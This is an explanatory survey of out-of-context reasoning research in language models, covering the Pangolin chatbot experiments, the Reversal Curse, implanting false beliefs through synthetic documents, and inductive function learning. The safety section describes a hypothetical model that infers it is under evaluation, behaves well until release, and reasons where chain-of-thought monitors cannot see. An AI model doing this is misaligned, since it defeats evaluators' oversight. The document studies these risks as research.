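# Out-of-context and in-context learning in language models, and what a model can compute in a single forward pass

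## Knowledge in the weights, knowledge in the prompt, and reasoning that is not written down

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model can use what it learned in training, which is stored in its numerical parameters, and information in the text it is currently processing. It can write out intermediate steps before answering, or answer immediately. In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, although the steps of that reasoning appear nowhere in the text available to it. In in-context learning, a model uses facts or examples given in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. The two overlap, although researchers often present them as opposites.

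### How a transformer produces one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A program first cuts the input text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen and sometimes more than a hundred. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

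Every position in the text has a running vector of its own, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, and it does so twice. If x is the vector at one position, then, leaving aside some rescaling, a layer performs

x ← x + attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + feed-forward(x)

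Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each position's vector, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of that position and each earlier one, converts these scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. This lets the position that holds "born" collect information from the position that holds "Swift". A layer runs many such operations in parallel, and none can use later positions, because the network has to predict text that does not yet exist.

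The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, often describe these blocks as the place where much factual recall happens. In their description, a block can take in a vector that represents a person and output one that carries information about that person. After the last layer, the network scores the final vector against every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.

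The model has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed in layer 40 can feed layer 41, at the same position or a later one, but never layer 39. Suppose that an 80-layer model needs one fact in order to look up another, and that the first fact becomes available only in layer 60. The second lookup then has 20 layers left, and if the circuitry for it is in layer 30, the model cannot use that circuitry. A longer prompt adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but it does not add layers.

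A model can get around this limit by writing a token. The program appends the token to the text, and the token's vector enters at the first layer, so every layer can work on it again. An intermediate result from the top of one pass can therefore become an input to the next. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the residual stream can hold. Later passes can also use the internal vectors of earlier positions, but only in layers above the ones that computed them. Only the token goes back to the first layer, and it is also the part that a human can read. A series of such intermediate results written before the answer is called a chain of thought.

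### What training changes and what the prompt changes

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and run the network over a very large body of text. At each position they compute a loss that measures how poor the prediction was, usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. They then calculate how the loss would change with each weight and move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This process encodes a fact in the weights to the extent that doing so makes some text easier to predict, and no step stores the fact as a sentence. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of process on a smaller dataset that developers choose for a particular purpose.

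A prompt changes the vectors that the network computes while producing its answer, but not the weights. These vectors disappear once the program discards the conversation. The context window is the text that can influence them, which consists of the prompt, any documents supplied with it, and whatever the model has already written.

An experimenter can give a model the same fact in the prompt or through training. Attention can fetch a fact in the prompt from its position in the text, but the network has to reconstruct a fact learned in training from whatever cues the prompt offers. If the cues are poor, the model may fail to retrieve the fact even when it could state it if asked directly.

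### The definition in Evans's primer

Owain Evans, a researcher at Truthful AI and the University of California, Berkeley, has done much to establish the subject. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer with a reading list, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is not in the context window. That reasoning may happen in the forward pass or, in some sense, during training.

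Evans's leading example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. This is a two-hop question, meaning that the result of one lookup is the input to another. Swift was born in 1989, and Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. The unnamed middle item, here the year, is called the bridge entity. When the prompt tells the model to answer immediately, it gives only Cela's name. In the other version, it first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, then gives the name. Evans classes the immediate reply as out-of-context reasoning and the longer one as in-context reasoning.

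The weights, the question and the answer are the same in both versions. In the longer reply, "1989" is already in the context window, so the model can use the year from the first layer in its search for the laureate. In the immediate reply, the model has to compute the year, or something that does the same job, early enough for the remaining layers to use it. Evans presents this account of the model's internals as a presumption, and the output alone cannot confirm it. Calling this a single pass is also a slight simplification, because a name such as Cela's takes several tokens and so several passes. But the model is already committed to a name after the first token, and it doesn't write out an intermediate step in any of them.

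In a December 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) described two ways a model that had learned "A implies B" and "B implies C" from separate documents might answer a question about A and C. It might retrieve the premises one after another while it processes the question, or training might already have combined them, so that the model needs to retrieve only the conclusion. Evans thought one-by-one retrieval very unlikely for a chain of a hundred premises, because a model that answers immediately has only a bounded number of forward passes. The two routes can also work together.

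### Origin of the term, and rival definitions

The term "out-of-context" entered this literature as a contrast to in-context learning. The workshop paper *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023) used it for an effect in fine-tuned models. *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment more fully. The experimenters replaced the names of famous people with random strings. They then trained a model on statements of which string stood for whom and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the strings. The statements affected how the model answered new questions, even though they never appeared in the context of any question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues chose the name to stress that separation and to prevent confusion with in-context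 learning.

They studied how far a model "internalises" a statement, meaning more than whether it can repeat it. In their example, a model has internalised the false sentence that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome to a greater extent if it recommends a journey to Rome when someone asks how to get from London to the tower. The "meta" in both titles refers to a further finding that a model internalises new statements more readily when they carry a mark that appeared with reliable statements earlier in training.

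Berglund, Stickland, Evans and colleagues (2023) adopted the term in *Taken out of context*, crediting Krasheninnikov's group, and applied it to reasoning. Suppose a prompt x and a training document d are related in a way that only a sophisticated understanding of both would reveal. A model M engages in "sophisticated out-of-context reasoning" if d influences its output M(x) and it is not allowed to write a chain of thought. For instance, d might be a paper that discusses a labelled dataset without reproducing any examples, and x an unlabelled item from that dataset; the model uses the paper's contents to guess the label. The definition also requires that the model would not have guessed the same label without d or some document with the same information.

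The definition depends heavily on the word "sophisticated", which Berglund and colleagues say they do not define rigorously. They mean the kind of understanding that human experts have and that simple statistical representations of word meaning do not capture. They also grant that practically all reasoning by language models is out-of-context to some degree, since it always relies on information from outside the prompt. Where the definition starts to apply is therefore a matter of judgement.

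Most later definitions keep the requirement that the premises come from training. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* studies simple relations such as "less than", where the model sees the axioms a < b and b < c only in training and then has to evaluate a < c. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and Clive-Griffin describe a model that combines observations scattered through its fine-tuning data, even though those observations appear in neither the prompt nor the chain of thought. They class this as a form of generalisation beyond the training distribution.

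Evans's primer uses a looser definition. One of its examples is the calculation 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), which the model has to complete without writing any intermediate steps. Reaching the answer, −1,595,272, takes four operations, and each after the first needs the previous result. Every number the model needs is in the prompt. Training supplied the ability to multiply and subtract, but no particular training document contains a premise of this problem, so it would be hard to say what a document's influence means here under the 2023 definition. Evans counts the calculation simply because the steps are missing from the context window. He acknowledges that other definitions exist and offers his own as the basic idea.

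### Premises and steps

The definitions differ because they mix two questions, where the premises are and whether the model writes out the steps. This goes back to the early presentations. A slide in Evans's *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, from his 2023 talk, compares two cases that differ in both respects. In one, the prompt contains "A implies B" and "A", and a chain of thought follows. In the other, the model has learned both premises from separate documents and has to answer at once. An audience member asked whether the two differences could be studied separately, and Evans agreed that they could and that it would be interesting. But the same slides also contain a definition, "Reasoning without Chain of Thought", that doesn't mention the premises.

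If the two questions are kept apart, they give four cases.

| | Steps written out | Steps unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| **Premises in the weights** | The Taylor Swift question, with 1989 stated on the way | The Taylor Swift question, answered at once |
| **Premises in the prompt** | "A implies B" and "A" in the prompt, then a written deduction | The bracketed calculation, answered at once |

The 2023 definition by Berglund and colleagues covers only the top-right case, while the 2026 primer covers the whole right-hand column. In-context learning, as most of the field uses the phrase, belongs to the bottom row, in both columns. It usually means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) treats as one part of a much wider range of adaptation to context. This usage doesn't require written steps. A model that receives ten labelled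 film reviews and immediately labels an eleventh is doing in-context learning, and it relates the examples to the new review inside the forward pass, where the process is as hidden as the search for Cela.

So Evans departs from the common use when he gives "in-context learning" as another name for in-context reasoning, where the intermediate steps are visible. If in-context learning has its common meaning and out-of-context reasoning has the primer's meaning, the case at the bottom right is both.

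When a model fails to combine facts stored in its weights without writing out its reasoning, it may have been unable to chain the steps within the available layers, or it may not have recalled the right facts. Berglund and colleagues give an example of how much recall depends on cues. If a model is told that it is taking an alignment test with examples from a named paper, it can easily recall what it learned about that paper. If it is given only one of the test items, it must first infer that this is a test, and which one. Putting the facts in the prompt while still forbidding written steps removes the problem of recall but not the problem of chaining. If the facts stay in the weights and the model can write out its steps, it still has to recall each fact, but each one it writes down becomes a cue for the next.

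### The dispute over the word "reasoning"

Some critics accept the experimental results but object to calling what they show "reasoning". Their objection is mainly to fine-tuning studies in which a model trains on scattered examples of a pattern and can afterwards put the pattern into words. For example, a model might train on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function that subtracts 176. The critics argue that the model could already represent "subtract 176" before fine-tuning, since it could answer questions about that phrase sensibly when given it in a prompt. On their account, each training step strengthens the connection between the unfamiliar function name and this existing representation, until the name alone is enough to activate it. The model can then describe the function using its ordinary abilities. The critics say that if this counts as reasoning, then a model reasons every time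 it produces a token.

Evans uses "reasoning" broadly, for both logical inference and probabilistic or inductive inference, and suggests that part of an induction may take place during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. This replies to the critics by stipulating a definition, but in the 2023 talk Evans proposed an experiment that could refute the claim. Evans there took reasoning to be the production of conclusions with a logical or linguistic form. The experiment compares two models, one trained on "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", and the other trained on only the first two statements. If the second model has deduced that A implies C, its behaviour and internal representations for that statement should resemble the first model's. A critic could accept a positive result and still object to calling the process reasoning.

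The critics' account seems strongest for single patterns that the model could already represent, but it fits the bracketed calculation less well. The model has no existing concept that links that string of numbers to −1,595,272, so it has to compute the result, even if its method differs from the one taught in schools.

A model may also give the right answer because it memorised that answer, or something close to it, in training. The output alone does not show whether this happened. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the problem with three ways a model might come to answer a question about the weather in German. The prompt may tell it to use German. The fine-tuning data may contain an example that matches the prompt exactly, including the German reply. Or the model may have learned only that a certain company makes a chatbot called Pangolin and, from a separate document, that Pangolin answers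 in German, so that it has to combine the two facts when a prompt mentions the company. The reply is the same in all three cases, but only the last involves out-of-context reasoning.

Evans concedes that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it. Researchers look for questions whose answers a model is very unlikely to have memorised, and he thinks the Taylor Swift question probably qualifies. The training corpus is too large for anyone to read and check, and outsiders cannot search it for most commercial models. Memorisation is easier to rule out with invented facts, because an experimenter who makes up a company and its chatbot knows which documents mention them.

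### Why safety researchers study it

People who oversee a model can inspect its chain of thought, or have another model read it and halt the work when a dangerous plan appears. This check misses steps that stay inside the forward pass. Berglund and colleagues were particularly concerned that a model under a safety test could, without any hint in the prompt, recall papers and code that describe the test, work out that it is being evaluated, and behave well until its release. They add that this would be much easier to prevent if the model wrote down its reasoning. In his talk, Evans said that if out-of-context reasoning is strong and improves with scale, models could form plans that nobody can read, or reconstruct facts that developers had deliberately removed from the training data, such as how to build a weapon. If it is weak, a model could gain new knowledge only by writing out its reasoning,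 and a monitor could stop it at that point.

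## Fine-tuning tests with facts stated in the training documents

In a typical test, experimenters invent a fact about something that does not exist, such as a chatbot or a film director, and describe it in a few sentences. They turn these sentences into a set of short documents and fine-tune a model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. The model then receives prompts that do not state the fact but that it can answer well only by using it, and it must reply without a chain of thought. Another model, not trained on the documents, answers the same prompts. If the fine-tuned model does better, the improvement comes from the documents. Because the documents state the fact outright (in other experiments the training data only imply it), experimenters are interested in what the model can do with the fact beyond repeating it.

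### The Pangolin experiments

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with an animal's name and a single task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives the international calling code of a country, and Albatross answers incorrectly. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question without mentioning its task. There were 100 questions for each chatbot, and the overall score was the average accuracy across the seven. A model that had learned Aardvark's task could still lose points if it hadn't learned the calling code for Zimbabwe.

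Berglund and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on one sentence per chatbot, with 300 copies of each sentence and up to five passes over the data. The fine-tuned model scored at most 6%. GPT-3 without fine-tuning scored 2%, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. The score was higher after one pass than after five.

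Berglund and colleagues then had ChatGPT reword each description 300 times, for example as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Replacing the identical copies with these paraphrases raised accuracy to 17%. They also added three more chatbots with both descriptions and examples of their behaviour, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. Adding these examples without paraphrases left accuracy at the baseline, but when the examples were included, rewording a tenth of the documents was enough to raise it. They leave open why paraphrases help. A plausible reason is that a model can reduce its loss on one sentence repeated 300 times by memorising the words, whereas 300 different wordings share little except the fact.

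Forgetting does not explain the low score, because even the smallest models learned to recite a chatbot's description in reply to prompts they had not seen in training. Accuracy at acting on the description rose with model size in both the GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA-1 family. Better out-of-context reasoning does not account for all of that rise, because small models also did worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt.

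In a harder version, the prompt replaced the chatbot's name with an alias such as "Latent's AI assistant", where Latent was the chatbot's invented maker, so the model had to combine two training documents. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9% on average. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions. It is hard to explain this unless they combined the two documents, because the document about German shared no keywords with the prompt.

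Berglund and colleagues also tested whether such a fact could change what a model learns from rewards. They trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

R = sentiment + 10 × (1 if the reply is in German, otherwise 0)

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1. The prompt was in English and gave no hint that German would pay. A model whose earlier fine-tuning had left out the Pangolin descriptions never found the bonus and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. A model that had read them was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and reached 9.16. Afterwards it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. An accuracy of 17% may look harmless, but reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to build on.

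### Statements that conflict with examples

Unlike the Pangolin data, the training set in *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) included statements that conflicted with the pattern in its examples. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant gave advice about broken objects and refused medical advice about body parts. The training set also included statements that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts, none of which appeared in the conversations. When a user asks about one of those body parts, the model can either refuse, following the pattern in the examples, or give advice, in line with the statements.

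Replies began with "Sure" or "Sorry", so Meinke and Evans could read the effect from the probabilities of those two tokens:

shift = log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with the statements − log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without them

Meinke and Evans reversed the sign of the log-odds shift where the statements prescribed refusal. Over 20 training runs, the mean shift was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. The effect is real but small, and the examples still determined nearly every reply. Meinke and Evans compare the effect to a rise from 1% to 3% in the probability of "Sure", although a log-odds shift of 0.58 raises 1% only to about 1.8%.

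Their experiment on model size used profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the European teachers in the example profiles were male and 80% of the African teachers were female, but the training documents also included statements that nearly all teachers were women in a country without examples, such as Italy. These statements shifted the predictions of every model tested. The shift was 0.31 for the smallest GPT-3 model, with about 0.4 billion parameters, and 0.52 for the largest, with 175 billion. Among the Llama-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter model shifted more than the 13-billion-parameter model.

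Meinke and Evans tested whether the model had merely learned that "female" tends to occur near "Italy". In one run they prompted with the capital city instead of the country, and in another they replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words such as "men" and "women". The shifts shrank to 0.31 and 0.35 for the largest GPT-3 model, so word association may account for part of the original effect, but not all of it.

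Model size mattered much less here than in the Pangolin tests. That may be because the statements competed with examples, or because this study measured small changes in probability while the Pangolin tests measured accuracy.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

Real training data contain both true and false statements, so it matters whether a model relies more on some sources than on others. Berglund and colleagues tested this with two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also showed which description was right. When asked about the other 20, GPT-3 gave TechNews's answer 98% of the time if TechNews had always been right, and 92% of the time if it had been right in three cases out of four. The model only had to state each chatbot's task. Early attempts to make it perform the task described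 by the more reliable source were inconclusive.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used aliases for famous people to separate learning how reliable a source is from learning facts from it. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, each statement identifying the person behind an alias began with one of two tags, both random strings. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did. The second stage contained new statements, some with each tag, and no questions.

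In that second stage, treating the two tags differently did nothing to reduce the training loss, which was almost identical for both. Yet the model later gave better answers to questions about the aliases whose statements had carried the reliable tag. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later documents. The effect became noticeable in models of about one billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the tags may have come to mean something like "the following is true" and "the following is false".

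If the tags did acquire a meaning, it was weak. In the first stage the model absorbed even the unreliable statements to some extent, probably because they put the alias next to the name, and this slightly harmed its answers. When the questions asked directly for the name behind an alias, statements with a brand-new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot explain this result.

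A source's reputation alone seems to matter little. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) attributed documents supporting a false claim to well-known institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and the model adopted the claim about equally in all three cases. The documents all agreed with one another, so the model had no other data showing that one kind of source predicted better than another, whereas the alias experiment provided such data for its tags.

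### The Reversal Curse

While working on Pangolin, members of the team noticed that a model fine-tuned on a sentence naming Johann Xavier Smith as the mayor of Icardsville in 2014 did not produce his name when the prompt asked for that mayor. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied this failure separately in *The Reversal Curse*. They use the term to mean that a model trained on "A is B" does not become more likely to produce A when given B.

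"The Reversal Curse" (Berglund et al., 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented names paired with invented descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always gave the name first, and another always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The paper then tested the model on questions in both directions and counted exact matches.

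| Order in the training documents | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of the scoring, because a model can reproduce a name exactly more easily than a long description. The zeros could hide partial learning, in which the correct name becomes more probable but not yet the most probable. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the dataset. They found no statistically significant difference in any of twelve training runs on four sizes of GPT-3, and in eleven of them the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one.

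"The Reversal Curse" found that models fine-tuned on facts stated in one order failed to recall them in the other. Changing the training settings, enlarging the dataset, and adding other facts that appeared in both orders did not help. Rewriting the data as instructions did not help either. Llama-1 models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with that answer" got over 80% of held-out questions right, but accuracy fell below 7% when the instruction put the answer before the question. GPT-4 easily reverses a statement in its prompt, so the failure does not come from an inability to understand that if A is B, then B is A.

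The test with real facts used celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. The two percentages have different bases, since the reverse test used only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied in the forward direction. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how often each fact appeared in each order in the training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

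### Why order matters

The explanation that Berglund and colleagues sketch follows from the training loss. For the sentence "A is B", the loss is a sum of terms, one for each part that the model predicts:

−log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

Only the last term connects A with B, and it measures how well the model predicts B given A. A training step that lowers it may change how the network processes A, so that the vector at A's position carries information about B. No term in the loss depends on predicting A from B, so the gradient need not also change how the network processes B, even though that would help if a later prompt supplied B and required A. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic". They also cite earlier studies of recall that describe the feed-forward layers as storing facts in one direction, from a key to a value.

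The alias experiment offers some support. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders of tag, alias and real name within a statement, and asked questions that used the alias and required knowledge about the person. When the alias came after the name, the model answered very poorly, as the explanation predicts.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger support without fine-tuning on invented facts. It estimates how adding a given sequence to the training set would change a model's weights, and through them its outputs, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. A training sequence that contained the key phrases in the same order as the test could have a strong influence, but reversing the order reduced that influence almost to zero. The calculation relies on a chain of approximations, and the models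 were private. Even so, the result concerns pretraining and matches that of the fine-tuning study, which appeared at about the same time.

Changing the training loss reduces the reversal curse, as expected if the loss is to blame. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, which was trained to fill gaps in text as well as continue it. On reversed questions about facts that had appeared name first, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A modified fine-tuning method, BICO, raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same total amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models with ordinary training. All these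 methods train the model in the missing direction, but none makes it deduce the reverse of a fact it has seen in only one order.

The celebrity figures describe a model from 2023 and are now out of date. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem will persist even with trillions of training tokens, because a few facts appear constantly in text and most appear rarely. A common fact will appear in both orders, which hides the failure, but a rare one may appear in only one. If they are right, a newer model should do better on well-known people but still fail on obscure ones. Asking it about Pfeiffer would be a poor test, because discussion of the Reversal Curse has presumably put that fact into training data in both orders.

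### Equality, order and transitivity

In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) attribute the Reversal Curse to an ambiguity in language. The word "is" can express identity, as in "two plus two is four", or attach a description, as in "students are humans", and only identity can be reversed. To avoid this ambiguity, they used mathematical relations between invented items. They gave each item a new token and trained only the input vectors of those tokens, so any logical ability that appeared must already have been present in the network's layers.

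The models learned to answer "Yes" or "No" to questions about whether a relation held between two items. After training on equalities in one direction, Llama-3-8B judged the reversed equalities correctly 75% of the time and Mistral-7B 65%, compared with a baseline of 50%. Shaki and colleagues conclude that even small models can avoid the Reversal Curse with proper training.

The result doesn't fully address the original finding. In a yes-or-no question, both items are in the prompt, and the loss on the answer changes the vectors of both during training. The celebrity question supplies only one item, so the model must retrieve the other, and according to the gradient explanation this retrieval should fail. Shaki and colleagues mention this difference but count it as a weakness of the earlier test. Ambiguity in the word "is" also cannot explain why the instruction experiment failed, since its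 wording did not depend on that word.

In their "smaller than" tests, when the training data contained only true comparisons between neighbours (v1 < v2, v2 < v3 and so on), Llama-3-8B accepted 97% to 99% of the comparisons that follow by transitivity. But it also accepted nearly all the reversed comparisons, which are false, so it was right on only 1% of them.

The model did learn something when false comparisons were added to the training data. Its accuracy on transitivity was 61% for items two steps apart and 90% for items nine steps apart. A model that worked through the chain step by step should be less accurate at nine steps than at two. People comparing numbers are also faster and more accurate when the numbers are far apart. The items' trained vectors, averaged over ten runs, lay in order along a curve, much like the model's own vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99. Training had apparently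 placed the items on a rough scale, and the model compared their positions. For equality, where a scale is less useful, accuracy fell from 57% at two steps to 45% at four.

The model could also avoid the chain because the added false comparisons included the reverse of the pairs in the test. A model that had learned that v5 is not smaller than v2 could infer that v2 is smaller than v5 without using v3 or v4. The high scores therefore show that the model could use an ordering stored in its weights, but they are poor evidence that it performed a many-step deduction.

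### Implanted beliefs

The Pangolin tests used a few hundred short documents per chatbot. Slocum and colleagues used about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each to teach a single false fact, a method they call synthetic document fine-tuning. Another language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and research papers as if the fact were true. One such fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They taught 24 false facts to separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B and checked whether the model would use them as it uses ordinary knowledge.

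The models largely applied the facts from their training documents to related tasks. A model trained on a false baking temperature for cakes would use that temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven, and the false fact also affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance. The model writes out the calculation for such an estimate, so the premise comes from its weights but many of the steps are visible. These tests measure whether a fact has become part of what the model knows more than they measure how much it can work out without writing out the steps.

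Most of the implanted beliefs persisted when challenged. Telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and should answer from first principles, lowered its agreement with the false claims only slightly. In four-turn debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, it often defended the claims. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, kept its implanted beliefs even when it reasoned for as many as 1,200 tokens. In one case, it wrote that 350°F was the usual advice but still chose 450°F.

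The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. A false claim's plausibility, measured by the probability the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question, predicted fairly well how firmly fine-tuning would implant the claim.

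Slocum and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements using the model's internal vectors. It usually labelled the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. In a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B, they trained classifiers specifically to tell implanted false facts from true ones. These detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events. Detection doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a fact, because the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text, and a classifier may have picked up on that.

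They also kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many distinct kinds of document the set contained. Compared with a set made only of paraphrases, more varied sets helped little when the questions asked about the fact directly, but much more when the model had to apply it. Paraphrases may be enough for a model to recall a fact, but using it elsewhere seems to require training documents that connect it with other things the model knows.

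Facts in the prompt produced weaker beliefs than fine-tuning on documents did. Slocum and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write system prompts that argued for a false fact as convincingly as possible. The best of these prompts could make a model use the fact, but the model often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen such beliefs by fine-tuning a model to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the fine-tuned model still gave up the facts under repeated push-back more readily than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

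### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining, where a fact may appear a few times among trillions of tokens. A fine-tuning test can show that a kind of generalisation is possible, and comparing models trained with and without the documents can identify its cause. The test is much less informative about how often the same generalisation happens in pretraining.

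The error could be in either direction. Berglund and colleagues note that a larger and more varied dataset could make the Pangolin task harder, since the model would have to find the description among far more facts. It could also make the task easier, because the model might connect each fact to broader knowledge.

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject also makes a model more likely to bring that subject up. Slocum and colleagues found that models mentioned an implanted fact in reply to questions only distantly related to it. Some could identify the fact when asked what false claim they had recently been trained on, but they named it about as often when asked for a recent true claim, which suggests that they named it because it was prominent. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced the problem, and so did adding a special prefix to every synthetic document, which the model could learn to associate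 with bringing the subject up. The Pangolin experiments did not use this prefix, and their models may have recalled the chatbots more easily than an equally obscure fact from pretraining.

A failed fine-tuning test is just as hard to interpret on its own, because the model might have succeeded with a different dataset, as it did in the Pangolin test when the training data included paraphrases. The Reversal Curse has stronger support than most such failures because influence-function analysis also found it in pretrained models.

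The most direct remedy is to vary the pretraining data, but this is expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying how much of the text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave notably worse, and adding documents about aligned AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. That drop may not come entirely from stated facts, because a document about a well-behaved system may show it in action rather than describe its conduct. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them.

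## Fine-tuning tests in which the fact is never stated

A set of documents can imply a fact that none of them states. For example, laboratory protocols might contain enough hints to identify a dangerous ingredient without naming it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can combine such hints. The paper calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning because the model has to infer something general from many separate observations.

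Each test has a hidden value z, such as the identity of a city or the formula of a function. The training documents and test questions come from different distributions, which both depend on z. The questions differ in form from the documents, and no document appears in the prompt. A model can do well only if it learned something about z during fine-tuning that it can use outside the training task.

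### Learning a function from single examples

Take the function 3x + 2. Each training document is a few lines of Python that import a function with a meaningless name, such as gtipfi, and print its value for one input. When the input is 19, the model learns to reply 59. That pair fits x + 40 or 4x − 17 just as well. A second document, in which −4 gives −10, rules out both. For anyone who assumes that the function has the form ax + b, the two documents settle the matter:

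a = (59 − (−10)) / (19 − (−4)) = 3

b = 59 − 3 × 19 = 2

The model never has both documents in its context window, and no document says that the function is a straight line. After training, the experimenters use a fresh prompt to ask the model for a Python expression that computes gtipfi, and they run the expression on a range of inputs to check it. The training data contain no definitions and no questions of this type.

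Treutlein and colleagues taught GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 19 functions at once, using 96,000 documents with inputs from −99 to 98. About half the documents gave a single input and output. The others combined functions from a subset of eight, including 3x + 2, for example by applying one function to the output of another.

As a baseline, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave the correct definition of one function when the prompt named a different function. They did this because a model that answered "x + 14" to every question would be right about one function without having learned anything. A model that always gave one of the 19 definitions, whichever function the prompt named, would score 1/19 on average, or about 5%.

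GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, but it struggled with more complex linear ones, such as 3x + 2 and −5x + 3. Results also varied widely between very similar functions. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, for which it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. It had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not identify which one.

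Familiarity with particular formulas does not seem to explain the model's successes. In a second experiment, the functions added or subtracted constants up to about a thousand, and the model did well even on x + 883, which is unlikely to be common in pretraining data.

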